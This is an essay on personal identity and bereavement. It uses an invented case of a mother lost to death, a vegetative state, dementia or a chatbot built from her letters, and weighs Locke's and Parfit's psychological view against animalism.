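# Personal identity and the loss of a person: biology, or beliefs, memories and hopes

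## What is being asked when we ask who has been lost

Philosophers who study personal identity ask what people are and what makes someone the same individual over time. Plato argued that a person is a soul, which outlives the body. Modern discussion mostly starts with John Locke, who in the 1690s tied a person's identity over time to consciousness, which his readers usually take to mean memory. Locke's successors hold that someone continues as long as the right sort of mental life continues (psychological continuity). Their main opponents, the animalists, say that each of us is a human organism and lasts as long as that organism lives. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Personal Identity*, most philosophers who have written on the question since the early twentieth century hold the psychological view. No answer to the more basic question of what we are has such a majority,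 and philosophers still defend the views that we are organisms, brains, souls or bundles of mental states.

Grief is studied mostly in psychology, where Freud's essay "Mourning and Melancholia" (1917) shaped much of the last century's work. A death connects the study of grief to the philosophy of personal identity, because the family say that they have lost someone, and philosophical accounts disagree about what that someone was.

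Take an invented case. Anna is seventy. She has a grown-up daughter, Kate, and an identical twin, Ruth, who is alive and well whatever happens to Anna. Four things might happen:

- Anna dies in a car crash.
- Anna's heart stops, and by the time the doctors restart it her brain has gone too long without oxygen. She breathes by herself, and her eyes open in the morning and close at night, but she will never be aware of anything again. She is in an irreversible vegetative state.
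- Anna has advanced dementia. She no longer knows who Kate is, or that she herself once taught chemistry. She still hums the songs she used to sing and she is still gentle with the nurses.
- Anna dies, and Kate pays a company to build a chatbot from forty years of her mother's letters. Kate asks it whether she should leave her job, and an answer comes back in Anna's turns of phrase.

The last of these is already plausible. The Humanist's *When Death Stops Being Final* opens with a woman asking the same question of an AI system trained on her dead mother's emails.

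The story stipulates that Anna, who is in a vegetative state, is unaware and will never regain awareness, because both facts are hard to establish in real patients. *Can she hear me?* describes the vegetative state as wakefulness without awareness, and doctors diagnose it largely from what the patient does or fails to do. *Assessing brain-muscle networks during motor imagery to detect covert command-following* cites an estimate that 40% of patients with disorders of consciousness wrongly receive this diagnosis. *Recovery of consciousness after acute brain injury* counts the state as chronic after three months when the cause was something other than a blow to the head, but "chronic" refers only to how long the state has lasted, not to whether it is permanent.

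Each outcome raises two questions, whether Anna is still there and whether Kate has lost her. After the crash, Anna is clearly no longer there and Kate has clearly lost her. Ruth is alive, but that changes neither answer. The questions are harder to answer for the vegetative state and the dementia. Kate can hold her mother's hand and say that she lost her mother years ago. That would make sense, but it takes some work to explain what she would mean.

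### One and the same, or only alike

Part of the trouble is that "same" can mean two things. In *The Unimportance of Identity*, Parfit gives the example of two white billiard balls, which may be exactly alike but are still two balls. If one is painted red, it is no longer like its earlier self, but it is still the same ball. Philosophers say that the red ball is numerically identical with the white ball it used to be, meaning that they are one and the same thing, whereas the two white balls are only alike.

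Numerical identity has no degrees. *Numerical identity*, an entry from the German bioethics centre DRZE, ties it to counting: there is either one thing or two, however alike the two may be. As a rough test, if someone says that a person's "identity" has changed a little, or mostly, they mean something other than numerical identity.

"Not the same person" can mean that one person has changed or that there are two people. We mean the first when we say "She is not the same person any more" about a friend back from a hard year abroad. A mother of twins means the second when she tells a visitor who has muddled them up, "That's not the same person." Parfit gives the example of a woman whose character changes after an accident. He notes that it is no contradiction to say she is not the same person, because one and the same person is now different in kind. He adds that someone may expect to be a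 different person after the wedding without thinking of marriage as death. When Kate says that her mother Anna, who has dementia, is not the same person any more, Kate might mean that Anna still exists but has changed terribly, or that Anna has gone and somebody or something else is in the chair.

This ambiguity has misled researchers. In 2015 Kevin Tobia gave people one of two stories about a railway worker, Phineas. In one, a head injury turns him from kind to cruel, and in the other, from cruel to kind. Tobia asked whether the original man still existed, and people leaned further towards "a different person" when the change was for the worse. In *One—But Not the Same*, Schwenkler, Byrd and colleagues repeated the experiment and added a plainer question, which was how many people the story describes, not counting the doctors and the two characters who argue about the case. They found the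 same effect as Tobia. On a seven-point scale, where higher numbers meant that the first Phineas was gone, the average was 3.32 when he turned cruel and 2.65 when he turned kind. But 92.0% of those who read that he turned cruel counted one person, as did 93.1% of those who read that he turned kind.

Their second experiment is closer to Anna's case. Jim has a head injury, and surgeons replace the damaged parts of his brain with stored tissue. Depending on the version, the patient who wakes up thinks and acts just as Jim did, has no memories from before the accident, or has no moral conscience. Agreement that "he is still Jim" was strongest for the unchanged patient, weaker for the one without memories and weakest for the one without a conscience, though the difference between the last two was small enough to be chance. The share of people who said the story was about one person varied little,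 from 86% to 93%, and was lowest for the unchanged patient.

These results are good evidence that people who hesitate over "still Jim" mostly don't mean that Jim has ceased to exist. They are weaker evidence about what people think existence depends on, because both stories follow a single body from the accident to the recovery room, and participants may have assumed that one body meant one person.

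People may also mean a third thing. Urminsky and Bartels, in *Identity, Personal Continuity, and Psychological Connectedness across Time and over Transformation*, imagine someone whose grandmother has lost much of her mind. The grandchild may talk of having lost her years ago and also mention visiting her that day and finding her more like her old self, without feeling any inconsistency. Urminsky and Bartels think such talk is about how much of what defines the person has lasted, which they call personal continuity. It has degrees, so it can't be numerical identity. They argue that counting shared features doesn't capture it either, since people readily accept large changes that they expected. For example, an eighty-year-old has little in common with herself at ten but may feel no break.

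### Four questions that the case runs together

Persistence concerns what it takes for Anna to go on existing, in whatever condition. The question is often phrased as when a person at one time is the same person as a person at another, but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out a problem with that wording. If being a person requires certain mental abilities, as Locke thought, then the patient in the vegetative state isn't a person. A rule about when two persons are one therefore doesn't apply to her, and Kate's question goes unanswered. The question that covers the patient's case is when someone who is a person now is identical with something, person or not, that exists at another time.

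A separate question, which philosophers call the characterization question, is what makes Anna the sort of person she is. It concerns the few properties that someone takes to define her, such as being a teacher or being Kate's mother. Anna can lose these to dementia while she still exists, and a chatbot can display some of them after she no longer exists.

Philosophers also ask what matters in survival, meaning the relation to some future being that gives you reason to care about it as you care about yourself. In the encyclopedia's example, surgeons are about to put your brain into another person's head. Whoever wakes up will be in terrible pain unless you or the other person pays a large sum beforehand. If you are both entirely selfish, which of you should pay? Suppose Anna learns on the day of her diagnosis that the woman she will be in ten years will remember nothing of her, and will suffer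 unless Anna sets money aside now. If Anna still sees a selfish reason to pay, then something besides memory must matter to her.

That is Anna's question, about her own future. Kate's question is what a mourner has lost, and the vocabulary of grief research helps somewhat with it. *Theories of Grief and Bereavement* (Boerner, Stroebe and colleagues, 2015) defines bereavement as the objective situation of having lost a significant person to death. Grief is the emotional, bodily, behavioural and social reaction to that loss. Mourning is what people do to express grief, under the customs of their culture. By these definitions, Kate is bereaved after the crash and while she types to the chatbot, but not at her mother's bedside, whatever she feels there.

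This definition takes the fact of death as settled, but philosophers disagree about whether a person in a vegetative state has died. If Anna was a mind, she stopped existing when her brain lost its oxygen, although no doctor would sign a death certificate. It seems best to use "bereavement" for the situation after a biological death and "grief" more widely, as ordinary usage already does. *Postmortem avatars in grief therapy* (2026) notes that people speak of grieving over a broken relationship, a dead pet, a ruined ecosystem, even a robot. Not every philosopher will grant that all of this is grief, and Richardson and Millar (2022), in *Grief and the non-death losses of Covid-19*, say that the answer depends on what one takes grief to be about. What Kate feels while Anna's body lives is called pre-death grief.

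Kate's question and the persistence question can have different answers even when nobody is ill. If Anna emigrated and broke off all contact, Kate would have lost a great deal, though Anna would be alive and well.

Chatbots also make it easy to confuse how we find out who somebody is with what makes her that person. The encyclopedia gives the example of fingerprints. A court may rightly use them to identify you, but you could survive without fingers, and a stranger could in principle have prints just like yours. Anna's turns of phrase were likewise excellent evidence, for forty years, that a letter came from her, but it doesn't follow that whatever produces them is her.

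### Three things called biology

People who say that a person is "just biology" could mean at least three things. They could mean the genome, the complete DNA sequence. They could mean the living organism, with its breathing, circulation and metabolism. Or they could mean the brain. In ordinary life these go about together. The four outcomes pull them apart:

| What happens to Anna | Her genome, in some living body | Her organism | Her brain | Her mental life |
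|---|---|---|---|---|
| Car crash | Survives in Ruth, almost exactly | Dead | Dead | Over |
| Vegetative state | Survives in Anna and Ruth | Alive | Keeps up sleep and waking, but not awareness | Over, by stipulation |
| Advanced dementia | Survives in Anna and Ruth | Alive | Badly damaged, partly working | Reduced and patchy |
| Death, then a chatbot | Survives in Ruth, almost exactly | Dead | Dead | Over, though a program imitates parts of it |

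The qualifier "almost exactly" is needed because identical twins develop a few genetic differences. *A sibling study of variation in parental mutation rates* puts the expected number at about five early mutations, in a sequence of some three billion letters. The genome column is therefore the same for all four outcomes, so the survival of Anna's genome can't explain why they differ for Kate.

In the vegetative state, the organism stays alive but the parts of the brain that awareness needs no longer work normally. *Beside Resting-State EEG in the Diagnosis and Prognosis of Patients* describes patients who still go through full cycles of sleep and waking, but who have severe and widespread disruption in the networks that connect the thalamus, a relay station deep in the brain, to the cortex. An animalist and someone who thinks that we are our brains can both appeal to biology, and they may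 well disagree about whether Anna is in that bed.

The brain also spoils any neat contrast between biology and mind. It is an organ, and it is where Anna's memories were.

### Beliefs, memories and hopes

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Personal Identity and Ethics* (2005) describes several kinds of mental link that can tie someone to her past and future. A memory links her to an earlier experience, and an intention links her to the later act that carries it out. Beliefs, goals and desires link two times by lasting from one to the other, and character does so by staying similar. Philosophers call these direct links psychological connectedness, which comes in degrees. Psychological continuity consists of overlapping chains of strong connectedness, so Anna at seventy can be continuous with a girl of six even if she remembers nothing of that girl's life.

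A person can lose any one of these features and keep others. Anna, who has dementia, no longer remembers her classroom or believes that Kate is her daughter, but she is still gentle. Someone who thinks that memory makes the person will say that little of Anna is left, while someone who puts character first will say that much of her remains.

Letters preserve a different selection. They hold the beliefs Anna was willing to put on paper, the memories she thought worth telling, and the hopes she had in 1994. The chatbot fills the gaps with material that did not come from her. In MIT Media Lab's *Can digital ghosts help us heal* (2025), the writer chats with a bot that imitates a man born in an Algiers slum in 1927, and finds that its replies sound like thousands of news stories and social media posts.

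Hopes often belong to two people. Anna hoped to see her grandson finish school, and Kate hoped Anna would be there. Boerner and colleagues say that bereaved people also lose the plans they expected to share with the person who died. So some of what Kate has lost was not only in Anna's head.

### The claim to be tested

The claim is that bereavement follows psychological continuity. On this view, the bereaved lose a particular continuing mind, when and to the extent that it stops. The claim has to be about loss and grief, because it would be false under the strict definition of bereavement, which begins with a biological death.

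Put that way, the view leads to predictions about Kate. If Anna is in a vegetative state, Kate's loss is complete on the day of the cardiac arrest, and there should be little left to lose when Anna's heart stops years later. With dementia, Kate loses her gradually, as the mental links break. Ruth's survival replaces none of what Kate has lost. The chatbot restores nothing either, unless a chain of mental links can run through a box of letters. If it can, and the copy is good enough, Kate should eventually stop grieving. That last prediction is uncomfortable, and it forces us to decide whether Kate has lost Anna's particular mind or only a mind of that kind, which the phrase "follows the mind" leaves open.

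Someone who thinks that Kate's mother was an organism expects a different pattern. On that view, Anna is lost when her body dies, and the earlier grief is over what has happened to a mother who is still there. If bereaved families report a second, separate blow when the body dies, that supports the organism view. But it is hardly decisive, because the same blow might come from the end of hope or of a daily routine of visits.

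The claim can also be about what people feel or about what it makes sense for them to feel. Kate might grieve as if her mother had gone, or sit by the bed sure that Anna is still in there, and be mistaken in either case.

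## The view that a person is a continuing mind

John Locke gave the psychological view its modern form in *Of Identity and Diversity* (1694). He starts with an oak, which grows from a small plant, loses branches and takes in new matter, but remains the same oak because one life continues in it. Locke says the same about horses and about human beings, whom he calls "men". Someone is the same man for as long as one life continues in one organised body. Locke does not extend this account to persons, as an animalist would.

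But Locke thought that "man" and "person" stand for different ideas. A person is a thinking being that can think of itself as the same being at different times. It does this through consciousness, so a person extends back exactly as far as the present self can still recognise past actions and thoughts as its own. To show the difference, Locke imagines that a prince's soul, carrying the prince's consciousness of his past life, enters the body of a cobbler whose own soul has just left. Everyone can see, he says, that the resulting being is the same person as the prince and should answer only for what the prince did. It is also the same man as the cobbler, and the neighbours would take him for the cobbler.

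The story has souls in it, but Locke doesn't think the soul makes the person. He had met a man who believed his soul had once been the soul of Socrates. Locke argues that even if this were true, the man was not the same person as Socrates, because he was conscious of nothing Socrates did. Sharing a soul with someone long dead would no more make him that person than sharing a few particles of matter would.

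Locke's distinction between a human being and a person fits Kate's situation when Anna is in the vegetative state. The human being who gave birth to Kate is still in the bed, but the person is gone.

Locke called "person" a forensic term, meaning that we use it to settle who owns an action and deserves the reward or punishment for it, whether in court or on the Day of Judgement. He thought that punishing Socrates awake for a thought he had only in his sleep, and never knew about, would be as unjust as punishing one twin for what the other did because they look alike. He also accepted the awkward result that whatever someone has permanently forgotten belongs to the man and no longer to the person. Courts do punish drunkards for things they can't remember, but Locke thought this was only because a drunkard can't prove that he has forgotten.

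### The general and the circle

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reid on Memory and Personal Identity* sets out the best-known objection, made by the eighteenth-century Scottish philosopher Thomas Reid. A schoolmaster flogs a boy for robbing an orchard. The boy becomes an officer, and he still remembers the flogging on the day he captures an enemy flag. In old age he is a general who remembers capturing the flag but has completely forgotten the flogging. If remembering makes someone the same person, then the general is the same person as the officer, and the officer is the same person as the boy, but the general is not the same person as the boy.

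That is impossible because identity is transitive, meaning that if x is y and y is z, then x is z. Memory isn't transitive, so identity can't simply be memory.

Bishop Joseph Butler had already objected, in *The Analogy of Religion, Natural and Revealed* (1736), that Locke's account is circular. Suppose Kate has a vivid picture of a storm on a ferry, but only Anna was on the ferry, and Kate heard the story as a small child. Kate seems to remember the storm but doesn't, and the obvious explanation is that she wasn't there. But then we need to know who was there before we can tell a real memory from an apparent one. Memory can therefore show me that I am the person who did something, but it can't make me that person. Butler is usually credited with this argument, though according to Ayers, in *Contemporary Reactions to Locke's Theory*, Leibniz had made much the same point earlier and less elegantly.

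Butler also made a weaker objection. He said that consciousness changes from moment to moment, so on Locke's view today's self has no more stake in tomorrow's self than in a stranger, yet no sane person would neglect their health for that reason. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out, this misreads Locke. His view requires only a relation between today's consciousness and yesterday's, and two different states of mind can be related.

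### Repairing the memory view

Locke's followers answered Reid by arguing that a chain of overlapping memories is enough to make someone the same person. The general doesn't remember the flogging, but he remembers being the officer, and the officer remembered the flogging. Such chains also account for small everyday gaps in memory. In *Reasons and Persons*, Parfit (1984) admits that he can't remember putting on his shirt that morning, but nobody would conclude that someone else put it on.

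Butler's charge of circularity was harder to answer. In 1970 Sydney Shoemaker proposed replacing memory with a nearly identical concept, quasi-memory. In Parfit's wording, I have an accurate quasi-memory of an experience if I seem to remember having it, someone did have it, and my apparent memory depends on that experience through the right kind of cause. Because the definition requires only that someone had the experience, not that I did, we can apply it without first knowing who that person was. Ordinary memories are quasi-memories of our own past.

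Parfit illustrates this with an imagined operation in which surgeons copy some of Paul's memory traces into Jane's brain. She wakes up seeming to remember a square in Venice, a city she has never visited, and seeing forked lightning strike both a bell tower and the funnel of a passing tugboat. Paul confirms that he saw exactly this, and he has kept the newspaper that reported it. Jane should conclude that she has a quasi-memory of how the lightning looked to Paul.

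One might object that Jane seems to remember *herself* seeing the lightning, so the memory still includes the "I". Parfit replies that the belief "this happened to me" normally accompanies a memory but can be separated from it. Jane can keep the image and drop the belief, as she would have to if she seemed to remember shaving and seeing Paul's face in the mirror. A few such quasi-memories don't make Jane into Paul, because the psychological view requires a great many of them, overlapping like strands in a rope.

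The clause about the right kind of cause excludes cases like Kate's ferry. Parfit's own example is a climber who falls and is knocked unconscious. His companion later tells him what he shouted just before the fall, and years afterwards the climber seems to remember hearing the shout. He did hear it, but people never recall the last moments before a blow like that, so the apparent memory comes from the later conversation.

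Sleep is a harder problem for a memory theorist than forgetting. A dreamless sleeper remembers nothing, and nobody later remembers anything from a dreamless sleep, so no chain of memories runs through the night. Taken strictly, the memory view implies that the dreamless sleeper in your bed was not you. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes Shoemaker's solution, which considers what a person's present mental states depend on instead of what she remembers. You believed at three in the morning that Paris is in France, although you weren't thinking about it, and you believe it at breakfast largely because you believed it then. Preferences and character traits persist overnight in the same way.

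This also answers people who say they would survive total amnesia, since many other mental features could continue without memory. Parfit says he would prefer amnesia to an operation that left him with a quite different and obnoxious character.

### Parfit's definitions, with numbers

Parfit bases the revised view on psychological connectedness, which consists of direct connections through memories, carried-out intentions, and lasting beliefs or desires. There may be several thousand of these connections between someone today and someone yesterday, or only one.

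Parfit calls connectedness strong when the number of direct psychological connections over any day is at least half the number that hold over every day in the lives of nearly every actual person. He offers this as a workable threshold and says that no precise definition of "enough" connections would be plausible. Psychological continuity consists of overlapping chains of strong connectedness.

To see how the definitions differ, suppose that Anna has 1,000 mental features at any time, and that each year she loses the 30 she has had longest and gains 30 new ones. Suppose also that about 1,000 connections from one year to the next is normal, so 500 are enough to count as strong. Parfit counts connections by the day, but years are easier to follow.

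| Years of Anna's life | Direct connections between them | Strongly connected? |
|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | 970 | Yes |
| 1 and 17 | 520 | Yes |
| 17 and 33 | 520 | Yes |
| 1 and 33 | 40 | No |
| 1 and 40 | 0 | No |

Year 1 is strongly connected to year 17, and year 17 to year 33, but year 1 is not strongly connected to year 33. Strong connectedness, like the general's memory, is therefore not transitive, so identity can't consist in it. Continuity avoids this problem. Each year has 970 connections to the next, so an unbroken chain runs from year 1 to year 40, although Anna at the end has none of the features she had at the beginning.

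If Anna hopes in March that her grandson will finish school, and still hopes it in April, that is one connection between her earlier and later selves, whether or not he ever finishes. If she also resolves in March to write to him and does so in April, acting on that intention adds another. In an earlier paper, *Lewis, Perry, and What Matters*, Parfit lists hopes, plans, loves and ideals as the things that may not last into someone's distant future. A person can keep her memories but lose most of these, which leaves her less connected to her earlier self than we would judge from her memories alone.

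According to Parfit's Psychological Criterion, a person today is the same as a person in the past if and only if the two are psychologically continuous, the continuity has the right kind of cause, and nobody else is continuous with the past person. He adds that identity consists only in facts like these, much as a nation is nothing more than people living together in certain ways on a territory.

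Versions of the criterion differ over what must cause the continuity. The narrow version requires the normal cause, which includes the continued existence of the brain. The wide version accepts any reliable cause, and the widest version accepts any cause at all. All three lead to the same conclusions in daily life, but they can differ when a machine copies a person. If a scanner reliably records a brain and builds an exact duplicate out of new matter, the duplicate is the original person on the wide and widest versions and someone else on the narrow one. If the scanner fails at nearly every copy and gets this one right by luck, only the widest version counts the duplicate as the same person.

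Parfit prefers the wide versions and defends them by comparison with artificial eyes. Suppose that a lens and a small computer send through the optic nerve the same signals that a healthy eye would send. The result would be just as good for the patient as seeing, even if someone insisted that it wasn't really seeing because its cause wasn't the normal one. Parfit thinks that continuity with an odd but reliable cause is likewise just as good as the ordinary kind. The comparison is less persuasive about identity than about what makes continuity valuable, because an eye is a tool for getting information about other things, and nobody had claimed that the patient was his eyes.

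This view does not require a soul or anything else non-physical. Parfit points out that someone who believes every mental event is just an event in a brain can still hold the widest version of it, because what makes something mental and what makes a person continue to exist are separate questions.

### Following the brain into another body

The strongest argument for the view comes from imagining a brain transplant. Suppose that surgeons move Anna's cerebrum, the upper part of the brain that does most of the thinking, into another woman's empty head. They keep Anna's old body breathing in a room down the corridor, but it is aware of nothing. The woman with Anna's cerebrum wakes up, asks for her daughter Kate and complains about the hospital tea as Anna would. It is hard to believe that Kate's mother is the old body rather than the woman asking for her.

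The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy adds a crime to the story. If the donor had robbed a bank, the recipient would remember doing it and look forward to getting away with it. A biological theorist would have to say that the recipient is innocent and merely deluded about having a past. Most people find that as hard to believe as the claim about who woke up. Both reactions suggest that we go by the mind when we judge who has survived and who deserves blame.

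Animalists mostly admit that the transplant case counts against them, but reply that the psychological view has worse problems. For example, it seems to imply that wherever there is one person, there are two thinkers, the person and an animal. A more important weakness of the case here is that the mental life moves with the brain, so people who think we are our brains will reach the same verdict as people who think we are continuing minds. To tell these views apart, we need a case in which the mind continues without the brain, or in which one mind splits into two.

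### When one mind goes two ways

People can live with half a cerebrum. Surgeons sometimes remove a whole hemisphere to treat severe epilepsy, even the left one, which controls speech. Suppose surgeons destroy one of Anna's hemispheres and move the other into a new head. Any psychological theorist will say that Anna wakes up in the new head.

Now suppose they move each hemisphere into a different head. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls the two recipients Lefty and Righty. Both remember Anna's classroom and ask for Kate. Each is psychologically continuous with Anna, so if continuity is enough for identity, Anna is both Lefty and Righty. But Lefty and Righty are plainly two people, and one thing can't be identical with two things, so continuity by itself is not enough.

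That is why Parfit's criterion includes the condition, called the non-branching rule, that nobody else is continuous with the past person. Under this rule, Anna is neither Lefty nor Righty, and she stops existing when the surgeons divide her brain. The rule has the peculiar consequence that Anna survives if the surgeons save only half of her brain but dies if they save both halves. If copying a mind counts as continuity, somebody could also kill her without touching her, by copying the state of her brain into another brain.

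Parfit uses this peculiarity to argue that identity is not what matters in survival. When the surgeons destroy the other hemisphere, Anna's relation to Lefty gives her everything that survival normally gives. When they save it, Lefty is unchanged, with the same memories and the same love for Kate. Anna's relation to Lefty must therefore still contain everything that matters in survival, even though in this case Lefty is not Anna.

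Opponents have to deny that the relation is as good as before, and some philosophers, including Ernest Sosa and Trenton Merricks, defend the importance of identity. Parfit imagines someone about to divide who protests that division can't be as good as surviving if nobody alive afterwards will be her. He finds the protest compelling but thinks we should resist it. One reason to resist it is that hardly anyone in her position would pay the surgeons to destroy one of the hemispheres, even though by the non-branching rule that would save their life.

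David Lewis tried to hold both that identity matters and that continuity matters. He proposed that if Anna is going to divide, two people are already sitting in her chair. They share their earlier stages, as two roads may share a stretch before they fork. The operation only separates them, so nobody dies and nobody turns into two. Lewis thought that if philosophy conflicted with common sense here, we should keep common sense, because otherwise "it would be difficult to believe one's own philosophy!"

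Parfit replies to Lewis by considering the person who will later be Lefty, as she is before the operation. Her present mental life is continuous with Righty's future life as well as Lefty's, because she and the future Righty have the same mental life at this point. Righty's future therefore gives her what matters in survival if that is continuity, but not if it is identity, because she will never be Righty. So Lewis can't hold that both are what matters. Parfit adds that Lewis's way of counting is like saying that East and West Germany were already two nations before 1945 because of what happened later.

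The rebuttal seems right to me as far as it goes, but it doesn't show which idea to give up. 

In *Reasons and Persons*, Parfit concludes that Relation R is what matters, rather than personal identity. Relation R is psychological connectedness, continuity, or both, with the right kind of cause. He also makes the separate and more controversial claim that any cause can be the right kind.

This conclusion also affects people who will never divide. Identity is all or nothing, but connectedness fades over an ordinary life, as it did in the table. Parfit considers someone deciding whether to save for old age. Saving is in her interest, because self-interest gives equal weight to every part of a life. But she might care less about the old woman she will become, because few of her present hopes and loves will last until then. Parfit says this is not irrational if connectedness is part of what matters.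 Anna, on the day of her diagnosis, could reason the same way about the woman she will be in ten years. Most people would be reluctant to let her, especially if that woman is going to be in pain, and this reluctance will come up again with Williams.

### Inside the teletransporter

In Parfit's teletransporter case, the original brain does not survive. You press a button on Earth. A scanner records your brain and body and destroys them, and a machine on Mars builds an exactly similar brain and body out of new matter. The person who wakes up there remembers pressing the button. Philosophers call this person your replica.

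As you reach for the button, you should expect to see Mars if continuity with any reliable cause is enough for you to survive. If you need your brain to survive, or if continuity must have its normal cause, you are about to die and should expect nothing.

You can't settle the matter by asking people who have made the trip, because they will all remember getting in and report that it worked. In Parfit's example, you think, "Snow is falling," just before you press the button. The replica wakes up with an apparent memory of having just thought this, and goes on to think, "So it must be cold." It seems to the replica that one thinker had both thoughts. If you and the replica are two people, that is false, but the replica can't tell this from its experience. Parfit concludes more generally, in a point he traces to Locke and Kant, that we can't tell from our own sense of having lasted since this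 morning whether some single inner thing has lasted or only a chain of mental states.

Parfit then changes the machine so that it scans you without destroying you. You are still on Earth, where you will die of a heart attack in a few days, and you can talk to your replica on Mars, who has forty years to live. Parfit calls this the Branch-Line Case. When you pinch yourself, the replica feels nothing, so you are clearly two people. Most of us would think this prospect almost as bad as ordinary death, but Parfit says it is about as good as ordinary survival, because the replica will continue nearly everything in your mental life.

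Many readers stop agreeing with Parfit here. Some of their resistance may come from the few days of overlap, since the replica is continuous with you as you were at the scan and will never know what you thought afterwards. But losing a few days of memory is not much like dying, so the overlap can't explain all of it. The rest seems to come from the thought that *you* will see none of those forty years. Parfit answers that this thought relies on a fact about identity beyond the continuities, and that there is no such fact.

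We can also reasonably doubt whether reactions to stories like this are evidence of anything. W. V. Quine complained that philosophers who tell them expect our words to carry more meaning than past use has given them. Parfit (1982), in *Personal Identity and Rationality*, replied that the stories reveal our beliefs, whatever they show about our words. We are strongly inclined to think that "Will that be me?" must have a yes-or-no answer even in the strangest case, and we can ask whether that belief is true.

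### Williams tells the story twice

Bernard Williams poses the most serious challenge to these reactions in *The Self and the Future* (1970). He describes the same procedure in two ways that lead to opposite verdicts.

In the first description, a machine exchanges the memories and characters of two people, A and B. Afterwards the experimenters will torture one of the resulting people and give the other a large sum of money. Before the exchange, they ask A to choose, on purely selfish grounds, which body should get the money. It seems he should choose B's body, because whoever wakes up in it will remember being A and will be glad of the choice. A and B appear to have swapped bodies, as the prince and the cobbler did.

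In the second description, someone who has you in his power tells you that he will torture you tomorrow, and you are frightened. He adds that by then you will have forgotten this conversation. Then he says that he will erase all your memories, change your character, and give you someone else's memories. If anything, this makes your fear worse, because you now dread a kind of madness as well as the pain. Yet the same things happen to A's body in the first description. If your fear makes sense, A stays in his old body and will feel the pain inflicted on it.

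Robert Nozick, in *Philosophical Explanations* (1981), replied that the second description omits the fact that someone else will wake up with your memories and character. On his account, you are whichever later being continues you most closely, provided that it continues you closely enough. If nobody else has your mind, that may be the damaged person in your own body. If someone wakes up in another body with your memories and character, you are that person instead. This removes the contradiction but has the same drawback as the non-branching rule, because whether tomorrow's pain will be yours depends on what the experimenters do to someone else.

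A defender of the narrow version can instead say that A never changed bodies, because a machine that copies memories between brains is not the normal cause of memories. This reply doesn't affect the transplant case, where the brain itself moves, but it doesn't explain the fear of torture. On the narrow version, wiping your mind ends your existence before the torture starts, so you should dread the wiping and be indifferent to the pain.

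Parfit objects to the second description's reliance on small steps. The captor takes away a little more each time, and no single step seems large enough to make your pain somebody else's. Parfit applies the same reasoning to a range of operations in which surgeons replace more and more of your cells, memories and character, until the person at the far end has neither your mind nor any of your body. If no small step can end your existence, you survive even that operation, which nobody believes. So either there is a sharp line somewhere in the range, perhaps where replacing just a few more cells makes the difference, or "Will that be me?" has no answer in some of the middle cases.

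Parfit chooses the second option and compares personal identity to the identity of a club that stops meeting. Years later, some of its members start a club with the same name and rules. If the old rules don't cover the situation, it may be neither true nor false that this is the same club, and anyone who knows which people met, when, and under what rules knows everything there is to know. He admits that this is hard to believe about ourselves. It is hardest to believe when we expect pain, because a person about to be tortured wants to know whether it will hurt, and a full description of the continuities doesn't feel like an answer.

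## The view that a person is a living organism

An animalist can tell the frightened person in Williams's story that they will feel the torture, even if the captor first wipes their memories and replaces their character. On this view, the person is a living human being, and the same human being is in the room from beginning to end.

Animalism is the view that each of us is a human organism. Paul Snowdon named it in 1991, and he, Peter van Inwagen and Eric Olson are among the philosophers who brought it into the modern debate. In *An Argument for Animalism*, Olson (2003) lists Plato, Descartes, Locke, Hume and Kant among those who denied the view, though it sounds too obvious to need defending. He guesses that nine in ten of the philosophers then writing about personal identity either rejected it or said things that ruled it out.

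The claim is about numerical identity. Anna and the animal are one thing, so she doesn't have an animal or live inside one. Olson leaves open whether there could also be people who aren't animals, such as gods. He also doesn't think the view makes us "mere" animals. We can be animals and more besides, just as Descartes was a philosopher but also a mathematician and a Frenchman.

### The animal in the armchair

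Take Anna on an ordinary evening when she is well, sitting in her armchair and thinking about supper. Olson's main argument, adapted to her, goes like this:

1. There is a human animal in Anna's armchair.
2. That animal is thinking.
3. Whatever is thinking in Anna's armchair is Anna.
4. So Anna is that animal.

The conclusion follows from the premises, so anyone who rejects it must reject one of them. Few people will deny that there is a human animal in the chair, and it is also hard to deny that the animal thinks. In *To be human is to be animal*, Olson points out that dogs can recognise their home and remember where they left a ball, and human animals are surely at least as clever as dogs.

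The remaining premise is that whatever is thinking in the armchair is Anna. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy sets out three problems with denying it. First, if Anna isn't the animal, two beings in the armchair are thinking about supper. Second, the animal seems to have every mental ability that Anna has, so by Locke's definition it is a person too. The animal doesn't persist by psychological continuity, so the psychological view is false of some people. Third, Anna can't tell which of the two she is, because the animal has all the same reasons she has for believing that it persists by psychological continuity, and it is wrong.

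The encyclopedia compares this to waking up after a machine has duplicated you, with no way to tell whether you are the original or the replica. Brueckner and Buford (2009), in *Thinking Animals and Epistemology*, argue that Olson's worry about knowledge rests on an implausible premise, but even if they are right, there are still too many thinkers in the chair.

### Three ways to deny it, and what they cost

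Sydney Shoemaker, who proposed quasi-memory, denies that the animal thinks. On his theory, a mental state is partly defined by what it typically causes. Pain, for instance, tends to make whoever has it cry out or pull away. He adds that these effects must occur in the same being that had the state. If surgeons move Anna's cerebrum into a new head, her present mental states will have their usual effects in the woman who wakes up with it, so that woman must be Anna. Anything that thinks must therefore go where its psychology goes. Organisms don't, so in his view they can't think.

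This reply avoids having two thinkers in the armchair, but it seems to imply that no organism of any species has a mind. The animal in the chair would be physically just like a conscious being, and would behave like one, without being conscious of anything, which is a lot to accept to save a theory of personal identity.

Harold Noonan accepts that the animal thinks but denies that it can refer to itself as "I". He says that a person must have the right mental abilities and persist by psychological continuity, and that "I" refers only to persons. When the animal thinks "I am a person", its thought is about Anna and is true. On this view, there is only one person in the chair, and Anna can work out that she isn't the animal because "I" never refers to an animal. But two beings are still thinking about supper, and merely because of what "I" means, the animal can't have a first-person thought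 about itself, even though it reasons exactly as well as Anna.

Lynne Rudder Baker says that the animal constitutes Anna, as a piece of marble constitutes a statue. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Animalism* (2014) explains her idea with a three-metre marble statue of an ogre. The statue gets its height from the marble, which would be just as tall if it weren't a statue, while the marble is ugly only because it is a statue. Baker thinks that Anna likewise gets her simpler mental states, such as pains and pleasures, from the animal, and that the animal gets from Anna the ability to think of itself as itself. On this view, "the thinker in the chair" could mean either Anna or the animal, which share their thoughts, and the argument fails because it treats them as one thing.

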